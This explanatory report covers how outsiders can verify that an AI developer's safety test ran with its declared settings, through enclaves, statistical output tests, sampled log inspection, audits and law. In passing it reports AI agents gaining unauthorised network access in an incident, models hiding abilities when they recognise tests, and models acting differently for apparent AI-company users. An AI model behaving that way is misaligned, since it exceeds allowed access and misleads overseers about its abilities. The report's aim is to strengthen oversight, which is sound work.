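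They also argue that KNOX could contain agents like those that gained unauthorised network access in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and that it could let regulators confirm that the operating system enforced the ban on such access. The hardware report doesn't currently give regulators enough information to confirm this. The type of filter they use for network calls also can't read the destination address, so it could cut Tarn-3 off from every network but couldn't allow the test network while blocking the open internet.

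### Looking inside the model

All these systems examine what a model writes or does, which may not reveal some failures, such as a model hiding an ability because it recognises a test. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a "glass-box" architecture for evaluators who need to study a model's internal computations.

The design puts the model in an enclave and gives the evaluator a standard interface for requesting internal signals without access to the raw weights. Everything that leaves the enclave passes through controls that limit how much an evaluator could learn about how the model is built. Three possible layouts distribute trust differently between the parties. The paper describes the hardware protection as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Because current processors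 are vulnerable to physical attacks, even the hardware protection depends on who can open the server.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has tried part of a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). The trial ran on enclaves supplied by their own company, Tinfoil. The team ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia H200 processors and attached vllm-lens, an AISI tool that copies a model's internal activity as it runs. Only a year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of support for multiple graphics processors as a limitation of the technology.

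An accurate record of the settings is more important when evaluators have internal access. Pour Demain's design would also let them steer the model by altering its internal activity during a run. This can reveal hidden abilities, but the altered model is configured differently from the one customers use. The signed record would need to list every such change, or a reader could mistake a result from the altered model for the ordinary model's behaviour.

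*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented. The glass-box design is a clear example of this gap.

### What the overhead figures compare

The reported costs of these systems range from under 1% to about 48 times, mostly because the teams chose different baselines:

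| Trial | Reported or calculated overhead | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 2.2 times the cost per token | The same compressed model on four unprotected processor cores |
| Schnabl and colleagues | About 48 times the cost per token | A 16-bit model on an unprotected graphics processor |
| Jin and colleagues | 25% to 38% more time | The same filters and agent outside an enclave |
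| Jin and colleagues | 18.5 times the hourly price | A much smaller server that could run the agent |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 33% to 38% more time | The same inspection tool without encryption |
| Duddu and colleagues | Under 1% more time | The same agent already inside an enclave |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype's enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and a graphics processor cost $0.12, a ratio of about 48. They give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the cost of unprotected processor cores ($2.61) relative to the graphics processor. They expect a version on graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times.

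Newer hardware already has a lower overhead than that in ordinary use. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia article for an overhead below 5%, but didn't measure it in the pilot. McCann-Sayles and Verma report 6.7% for GLM-5.1 without the inspection tool. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that tuning the software removes most of the overhead on a more recent generation of chips.

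Encryption slows the inspection tool more than normal software because it mainly slows the link between the main processor and the graphics processor. Normal software sends one instruction per token over this link, while the tool sends hundreds. The tool is also slow without encryption. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption. With both, an evaluator would wait almost five times as long as in a normal run, although encryption adds only 38% to the tool's time.

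For most tests, computing overhead is no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

### What each signature ties together

A signed report is useful for verifying a declaration only if it covers the items that somebody declared. The four systems cover quite different ones:

| Trial | Model | Test or task | Safeguard | Output |
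|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Hash of the weights | Hash of the test code and questions | None | Each customer's prompt and answer, with the audit score |
| Trask and colleagues | Serving software, with no weight hash described | Code that both sides approved | None described | Private responses, which people scored outside the enclave |
| Jin and colleagues | None, because an outside service runs it | None | The filter's code, but not its model | The answer, and the question in the full design |
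| Duddu and colleagues | Hashes of all the models used | The user's request and the policy made from it | The monitor's rules and decisions | Every tool call, in order |

Tarn would need parts of several designs. The audit protocol from *Attestable Audits* would tie Tarn-3's weights to the 200 tasks, and a monitor like the one in KNOX could record each command the model ran. The classifier would have to run inside the enclave with its threshold, and none of the four trials ran a commercial safety system in an enclave. No trial has yet published a safety score that outsiders can trace to the version of a commercial model that customers use.

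The link to customers must also cover more than the weights. If Tarn adopts the inference protocol but keeps its classifier on another server, raising the threshold in July won't change the hash of the weights, and every answer will still carry a valid signature and the March score. If the classifier and its threshold were included in the hash, the enclave would not start with the new setting until an auditor had tested it.

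## Statistical checks and sampled inspection of runs

Even if the server has no enclave and produces no proofs, an evaluator can check runs by comparing the model's answers with those of a trusted copy, or by having the developer record every run and then inspecting a random sample of the records. Both methods work on ordinary hardware, but they give probabilistic evidence, and each can miss departures that matter a great deal in a safety test.

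### A test that needs only the answers

Most research on comparing answers comes from the worry that companies renting out access to openly published models might save money by secretly running a smaller model or a *quantised* one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, found them often unreliable in tests of usefulness and safety.

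Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a test that uses only the text of the answers. The hypothesis is that the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as a reference copy, which the evaluator runs on its own computer. The test has four steps:

1. The evaluator sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on the reference copy.
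2. It scores every answer. At each position, the reference copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so a predictable answer has a low score.
3. For each prompt it computes r, the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. It sorts the 100 values of r and measures how far they are from an even spread between 0 and 1.

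If the models are the same, the service's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and it is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100 reference answers. If they differ, the values of r tend to bunch together. The measure of unevenness is the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, the values 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of about 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. With 100 prompts, a genuine copy produces a statistic above roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, and the evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the statistic exceeds that threshold.

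An honest service therefore fails about one test in 20. An evaluator who tested it every week for a year would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single failure is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

How often the test detects a change depends on the kind of change. Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over all shares of replaced answers, from none to all. The average was between 86% and 90% for hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's refusals, and between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was about 5%, no higher than the false-alarm rate.

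The result for hidden prompts is encouraging, but those prompts probably change the style of almost every answer. The extra line in Tarn's example tells the model to decline security questions, so it would leave most ordinary conversations unchanged. An evaluator would have to include security questions to notice it.

The test also needs a reference copy, which limits it to open models unless the developer cooperates. Tarn would have to deposit the declared weights with someone the evaluator trusts.

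### What the comparisons miss

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods and concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its quantised copy's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked to identify itself, a model gave at best the name of its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

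An older statistical test, which compares two sets of answers position by position, detected quantised copies of some larger models. But the test did no better than chance when the provider replaced only 20% of the answers. Looking for identical answers also failed, because even with randomness switched off, commercial services and local copies of the same models never matched exactly across 100 prompts.

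Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A provider that wants to save money gives its customers a cheaper model, but in a safety test Tarn might give the evaluator an unusually cautious model and its customers the ordinary one. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the tested model with the one customers use, and to test the customers' model with prompts that Tarn can't distinguish from normal traffic.

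Another difficulty is that honest services run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties, or default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by finding the single temperature at which a batch of answers looks most typical of the claimed model, then counting the answers that still look highly improbable. It flags a service if the count is higher than a range of legitimate settings would explain.

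An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The study compared the audit with Zhu and colleagues' test in two set-ups. When that test had to tolerate the same variety of honest settings, it caught none of these substitutions.

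However, in one set-up where the other model was the previous release of the same size, the audit never caught it at 10% and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. Tarn's declaration is supposed to rule out using an earlier version. The tolerance for honest variation is also a drawback here. A customer may not care whether a service adds a default system prompt or changes the temperature, but Tarn has declared both, and *API-TAIL* treats many such changes as innocent.

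### Watching for later changes

Some services also return *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to several possible next tokens. Cai and colleagues found these to be the strongest software signal, but providers can withhold them, and they vary slightly between machines.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used log probabilities to test whether a service had changed over time. On each occasion, they sent the letter "x" several times, requesting one token in reply each time. They averaged the log probability of each candidate token and compared the averages from two occasions. To decide whether a difference was larger than noise, they repeatedly shuffled all the measurements into two random groups and counted how often these groups differed at least as much.

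In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older text-based test. The team then monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers the team contacted about earlier suspected changes said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

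This method would suit Tarn-3 because it doesn't need a copy of the weights. The evaluator could record log probabilities during the March test and compare them with those from the service customers use in July. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. The test also reacts to new hardware and can't distinguish a hardware change from a new model, so a difference in July would justify questioning Tarn but wouldn't show that it had broken its declaration.

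### Recomputing an answer despite numerical noise

An evaluator with a trusted copy can check much more if it also knows the random seed. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely. *DiFR* cites a test in which one model, with randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. But rounding differences are small enough for an evaluator to recognise them as noise.

To choose a token, most serving software gives each candidate a score, adds a random number that depends on the seed, and picks the highest total. The evaluator can regenerate the same random numbers. It feeds the finished answer through its own copy and computes, at each position, the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the service actually returned:

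gap = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the evaluator's token, c is the service's token, ℓ is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is the random number. If the evaluator and the service chose the same token, the gap is zero. If the totals are 7.31 and 7.30, rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen, but if they are 7.31 and 3.10, the service probably ran something else.

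Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and an incorrect seed after 100 to 500 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder to detect. For one model, the method missed this change when the evaluator accepted answers from different types of hardware, but caught it within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same hardware.

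Recomputation also takes less computing time than the original run, because processing a finished answer is often three to five times faster than generating it. It works on the model that customers use, unlike the zero-knowledge systems that convert a model to whole numbers. However, someone other than Tarn needs access to the weights.

*DiFR* also tests short fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which can reveal 4-bit quantisation after two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Tarn could write 1,000 polite refusals by hand, run Tarn-3 over them and submit matching fingerprints. So in a safety test, the evaluator also needs to check the choice of tokens.

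None of these methods can detect a change that doesn't affect the model's answers. For example, Tarn could declare a monitor that reads every session and only sends alerts to staff, then switch it off without changing any answer. Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 changes only the answers that score between those values, and an evaluator who sees a refusal may not know whether the model or the classifier produced it. The evaluator needs records from the system around the model to check settings like these.

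### Sealed records, then a random sample

Tarn's server could write a record of each attempt that includes the prompt, seed, answer, classifier score, monitor verdict, tool calls and network rules. Reading and recomputing all of them could be expensive or expose too many secrets, so the evaluator inspects a few:

1. Tarn hashes every record into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the registry.
2. After the registry has confirmed receipt, the evaluator draws a random number that selects some of the records.
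3. Tarn opens those records.
4. The evaluator recomputes the answers and classifier scores and compares the settings with the March declaration.

The last step is essential because Tarn can hash a false record as easily as a true one. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which uses sealed records to check outsourced training, relies on replaying selected steps for the same reason.

The order of sealing and selection also matters. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) apply the method to the parts of a single computation. If the selection depends only on the sealed records, a cheater can seal a false set of records, see which parts the inspector would choose, and start again until the selection misses the false ones. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If an inspection would normally catch the fault 95% of the time, a cheater would need about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second.

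The random number therefore has to come from an outside source, after the registry has accepted exactly one set of records. *VeriLLM* (2025) likewise draws its audit positions only after everyone has posted their commitments. Lim and Yong add that a developer may refuse to open a record after seeing which ones the evaluator picked. As with unopened declarations, the simplest rule is to count a refusal as a failure.

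Sampled inspection can work well for checking monitor coverage. Suppose Tarn declares that a monitor reads every session, but it reads only one in ten. If the records are accurate, checking two randomly chosen sessions will reveal the problem with 99% probability. A dishonest developer could hide the lack of live monitoring by running the monitor on the missing sessions before sealing the records. This would be harder if the registry collected a root every few minutes during the test.

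### How many records to inspect

Suppose a share p of the records contains a wrong setting, and inspecting such a record always reveals it. The chance that n randomly chosen records all look correct is close to (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 0.051 for 58 records and 0.0485 for 59, so the evaluator needs to inspect 59 to have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong setting, whether there are 10,000 records or 10 million.

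| Records with the problem | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 6 of 141,006 (about 0.004%) | About 55,400 |

The last row needs a different formula because the sample takes up much of the log. If b of N records have the problem, a sample of n records misses them all with probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵇ. Setting this to 0.05 with b = 6 gives n/N = 0.393, so the evaluator has to inspect 39% of the log. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reaches the same limit for compressed model files, where the work of sampling approaches that of checking everything as tampering becomes rarer.

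If 59 sampled records are all correct, the evaluator can conclude that a fault in 5% or more of the runs would probably have shown up, but not that every run was correct. In a safety test, a few false records can decide the result. If Tarn-3 really completes 28 attacks in 1,000 attempts, Tarn has to falsify only nine records to report 19 and pass. A sample of 59 would include at least one of those nine about 42% of the time, and the evaluator would have to inspect about 280 records for a 95% chance of finding one. With only 1,000 attempts, the evaluator might as well recompute them all.

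Sampling suits large commercial services better. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor send requests that look like a normal customer's and then demand proofs about how the service produced the answers. In their example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches a bad answer 1% of the time. Auditing about 3,000 requests then gives a 95% chance of detecting the cheating, even if the service handles billions a day. Their prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

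Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. Neither assumption fits Tarn's test well, because the developer gains a lot from changing a few results and knows who the evaluator is.

Inspections that detect a fault only some of the time require a larger sample. If each check detects a wrong setting half the time, finding one that affects 5% of runs takes 119 inspections instead of 59. But a larger sample doesn't help if the check can never detect the fault. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studied checks that accept a recomputed answer if it is similar enough to the original. Some false answers fell within the allowed difference, including one that reversed a fact, so checking more such answers would have produced more wrong approvals.

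### A proposal for rival governments

Sampling can't find a run that Tarn left out of the log. In the March test, the evaluator can check for missing records by counting them, because it knows there should be 1,000 attempts. Nobody outside a company knows how many requests its data centres handle, so an outsider can't check those records the same way.

A working draft for verifying AI agreements between rival states proposes putting optical splitters on the cables into and out of groups of AI servers, to copy all the traffic to simple devices that hash it. The verifying country would receive only the hashes, and the data centre's owner would keep the traffic. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into a closed auditing system inside the data centre. Computers from each country would repeat the work there, and both countries would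 check everything that left the system.

The proposal is meant for countries that distrust each other's chips, so the two sides would need to agree only on parts they can take apart and inspect, such as the splitters and one-way cables. It depends on several difficult conditions. The verifier has to know about every data centre, guards or sensors have to prevent tampering, and the owner has to record enough detail for the computers to repeat the calculations exactly. The proposal also needs a way to distinguish cheating from a broken machine.

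If someone built such a system, it could help verify an item in Tarn's declaration that evidence from the model's own server covers only partly. A tap outside the server would record any connection to the open internet, but it would not reveal an open route that the model never used.

### Settings and rare consequences

In a real incident, a problem affected six of 141,006 runs. An inspector sampling runs at random would have to check about 55,400 for a 95% chance of finding one of the six. But harmful behaviour may be rare even when the setting that allows it is common. Suppose an open internet connection was available in 5% of 141,006 runs, or about 7,050, and the model misused it in six. An inspector who checked the network setting would need only 59 records for a 95% chance of finding a run with an open connection, roughly 940 times fewer.

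Checking a recorded setting, such as "internet reachable: yes", is also easier than deciding whether an agent's long series of commands amounted to an attack, which takes judgement. Reading transcripts is still worthwhile because some faults involve settings that nobody thought to record.

The saving depends on the log recording the actual setting during the run. If the software merely copies "test network only" from a configuration file, all 141,006 records will look correct even if a router is misconfigured. It is better for each run to start by trying to reach an outside address and logging the result before the model begins work.

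## Auditors, evaluators and legal duties

A person from outside Tarn can also check the settings directly, by reading the threshold from the running server or trying to open a website from the test network, and then sign a statement of what they found. They can examine things a processor's report doesn't cover, such as a router outside the server or a task list that somebody shortened after scoring. The statement's value depends on what they examined, how much access Tarn gave them, and who paid for the work.

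### Controls on one date and over several months

Accountants have standard forms for such statements. One is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which customers often ask a technology company for before trusting it with their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. An independent accountant examines the company's *controls*, the procedures and automatic checks that keep a system secure, and gives an opinion on them.

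A *Type 1* report covers a single date. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls existed on that date and were designed to achieve their purpose if people followed them. A *Type 2* report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures those tests found.

Suppose Tarn has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to the classifier's threshold. A Type 1 report dated 1 March could truthfully call this a good rule, and the engineer could still leave the threshold at 0.60 a week later.

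A Type 2 report for January to June is better evidence, but it could miss the same error. The accountant might pick 25 threshold changes at random and find that all 25 followed the rule. That gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 11% of the changes broke it, so the one change that affected the test could still have done so. Even an accountant who found that change might give a favourable opinion, because a single failure in six months can be too minor to change the overall conclusion.

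SOC 2 deals with a company's routines, but a reader of Tarn's result cares about the few days in March when the test ran. If those were 8 to 12 March, an accountant could examine a narrower claim, such as "the eight declared settings were in force from the first attempt to the last". The accountant would need to be present during the test or have records that Tarn couldn't have edited.

### An opinion or a list of findings

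Both types of SOC 2 report contain an opinion. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the accountant instead carries out a fixed list of checks and reports each result without an overall conclusion. One finding might read: "At 9.05 on 8 March the server's blocking threshold was 0.60. The declaration gives 0.80." Readers must decide for themselves how the difference affects the test result.

Each item in Tarn's declaration raises a question about design and another about operation, and an accountant could check most of the operation questions with a simple procedure:

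| Item | Design on 1 March | Operation from 8 to 12 March | A possible agreed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The release process identifies the final files | Every server loaded those files | Hash the loaded files and compare with the record |
| System prompt | Only approved text can go live | The 900-word text opened every session | Compare the text in 50 sessions with the declaration |
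| Sampling settings | Single requests can't override the defaults | Every attempt had the declared temperature and limit | List all attempts that a token limit cut short |
| Classifier | Two engineers approve each change | Version 4.2 blocked at 0.80 throughout | Read the version and threshold every morning and evening |
| Monitor coverage | The software sends every tool session to the monitor | The monitor read them all | Match session numbers with the monitor's log |
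| Tools | A list limits what the model can call | No browser was available | Try to open a browser from a test session |
| Network access | The firewall blocks outside addresses | The block held | Try to reach five outside addresses each day |
| Evaluation protocol | Exclusions need the evaluator's consent | Nobody dropped a task | Count the scored attempts and compare with 1,000 |

The checks in the right-hand column are precise but leave gaps. Reading the threshold every morning and evening would miss a change that lasted from ten until four. If the list had no network check, the accountant would have no duty to look for an open connection. When giving an opinion, the accountant instead decides what to examine and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

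For a short test with eight known settings, the list seems the better choice, as long as the evaluator or a regulator writes it. If Tarn wrote the list, it could leave out the one check it expected to fail.

In either kind of engagement, the accountant needs something definite to check, such as "blocks at a score of 0.80 or above". A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to test properly.

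Accountants are starting to add technical tests to these older forms. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this market's success. Quarterly retesting is better than an annual visit, although a threshold that Tarn raised in July might go unnoticed until the next round.

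### What outside assessors do now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, has published its own account of third-party assessment. It sorts the work by purpose:

- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, review how it designed them, or examine the argument that leads from the results to a decision to release the model.
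- Robustness: outsiders apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation: outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal tests.

Confirmation benefits most from a declaration record. To rerun a test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that these are often hard to get. If Tarn had filed its declaration on 1 March, the assessor could at least tell which settings to ask for and whether Tarn had supplied different ones.

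Reviewing documents is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. The Forum acknowledges that documents show how a system is meant to work, not how it actually works, and that a review covers only one point in time. Such a review is close to what accountants call a Type 1 report, so it wouldn't help with the 0.60 threshold.

The Forum also recommends reviewing a test's methods early, while the developer can still change them. For Tarn, that means before 1 March. A reviewer who thinks "fewer than 20 completed attacks" is too lenient can then get the pass mark revised without anyone suspecting that the scores prompted the change.

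Supplementation is useful, but it isn't an independent check, because a biologist who helped Tarn write its test would later be judging their own work. California's new law on AI auditors forbids this in the audits it covers.

### How much access is enough

The Forum's members and the advocates of auditing disagree most clearly about access. The Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for deep access to models' internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, the auditing institute that supplied private prompts for the double-blind trial on a Google model. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing.

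Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one particular system.
- At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole.
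- At levels 3 and 4, auditors take still less for granted. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Today's auditors can therefore catch an honest mistake at Tarn much more reliably than a deliberate swap. For a reader who suspects Tarn of lying, a level 1 audit adds fairly little assurance beyond the company's own statements.

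Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when an important one changes. Tarn's eight items could serve as those conditions. The March finding would then have expired when the company raised its threshold to 0.95 in July, without anyone having to prove that the product had become less safe.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. Such standards help only if developers accept them. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which suggests that evaluators are in a weak position to insist on such conditions.

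### Who chooses and pays

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst problems. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

The usual remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest come from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. This last idea addresses the problem most directly but is the least developed.

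Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing and models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also had to use a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An organisation that needs a donation of that size to do its work can't easily risk falling out with the donor, though none of this shows that METR's findings were lenient.

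Governments could avoid this problem by doing the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. It argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also points out a weakness in the framework, which is that CAISI couldn't block a release. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so understaffing at the agency could let models be released without a completed assessment.

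### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, mainly to verify that the companies were slowing down as promised. Under the terms reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

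Embedded evaluators could provide very good execution evidence. Someone with a desk at Tarn could watch an engineer set up the test server, see the 0.60 on the screen and ask why it was there. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks this kind of contact matters more than documents, because an auditor who can't talk to staff can't get anything done, whether they have a million files or none.

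But Chiodo also worries that evaluators who work in the same office as employees and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months might reduce the risk, but they would leave just as they were becoming familiar with the company.

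Both critics also dislike the right to redact. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, and Chiodo thinks a company that asks for it at the outset has already lost the safety argument. Developers do have some legitimate secrets, including a classifier's exact threshold.

A record holder could make redactions easier to check. On the day they finish the full report, the evaluators could hash each paragraph and lodge the hashes with the record holder as a Merkle tree. Readers of the public version could then see how many paragraphs were missing. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could confirm that it was the original and judge whether each redaction was fair.

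### What an auditor can check without better tests

Weak tests limit even a well-funded audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The Frontier Model Forum says that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

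Models may also respond differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that Tarn's declaration should have included an item on what the model can learn about its user. If the evaluator's account name appeared in every session, the test could have followed all eight declared settings and still measured slightly different behavior from what customers see.

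These objections apply mainly to the claim that the settings were good enough. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to read a threshold, hash a file or count 1,000 attempts. So it makes sense to ask auditors for firm statements about what ran and much more tentative ones about whether it was safe.

Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Her warning deserves some weight because it runs against her firm's commercial interest. A narrow scope can also defeat the purpose of an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

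### Choosing a record holder

Keeping the record is a much smaller job than auditing, because the holder doesn't need to understand the model. The holder does need to refuse requests for favours and still have the record in ten years. Ideally, it shouldn't be the organisation that runs the test.

Government institutes have secure premises and don't depend on developers for fees, and AISI already receives unreleased models. Their main weakness is that policy can change quickly. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, then signed another in June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. A registry based on such an order could end just as abruptly, so creating one by statute would be safer.

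AVERI, or a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, could start sooner. These organisations know what a useful declaration contains and could reject one that left out the token limit. But many evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model. They would also have to leave the records of their own tests to another such organisation, and there are few of them.

Accredited auditors are used to keeping files for years and being accountable for them, but the developer is usually their client. Embedded evaluators are the least suitable to hold the records. Their notes would be valuable evidence of what ran, but the notes would be kept in the developer's building, and the developer could claim a right to redact them.

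None of these candidates is ideal, but Tarn can use more than one. It lodges only a short hash, so a government institute and an auditing firm could each keep a copy at almost no cost. A dishonest change would then need both to cooperate, and the record would survive if one closed.

### What developers must declare

The EU, California and the White House have all set out rules or promises about AI safety records, but none requires a developer to file a test's settings with an outsider before the test begins.

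| Rule | What the developer declares | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A safety framework, and a report on each covered model | The EU's AI Office | The model report is normally due before the model goes on sale |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public | The model report is due by the day of release |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nothing new; auditors register and report | A state agency, for auditors' details | In stages up to 2029 |
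| White House accord (voluntary) | A process for internal controls | Left open | By 31 December 2026 |

Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The Code also calls for signatories to keep documentation on their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. These files would help an investigator, but they aren't a declaration record because the developer holds them. The model report comes after testing, when Tarn would already have seen its scores.

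California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closer to requiring developers to do what they say. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Stelling and colleagues note that breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that makes a material change to the framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Tarn could therefore still relax its rules after a bad result, but it would have to disclose the change.

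The bigger problem is that frameworks rarely contain anything as definite as Tarn's eight items. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for a regulator to fine them for not taking those steps. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The criteria were demanding, and some companies may have improved their frameworks since.

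California added rules for auditors in September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that SB 813 became law on 9 September, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January. Details of both new laws come from a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

From 1 January 2029, under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors face several duties that bear on Tarn's case:

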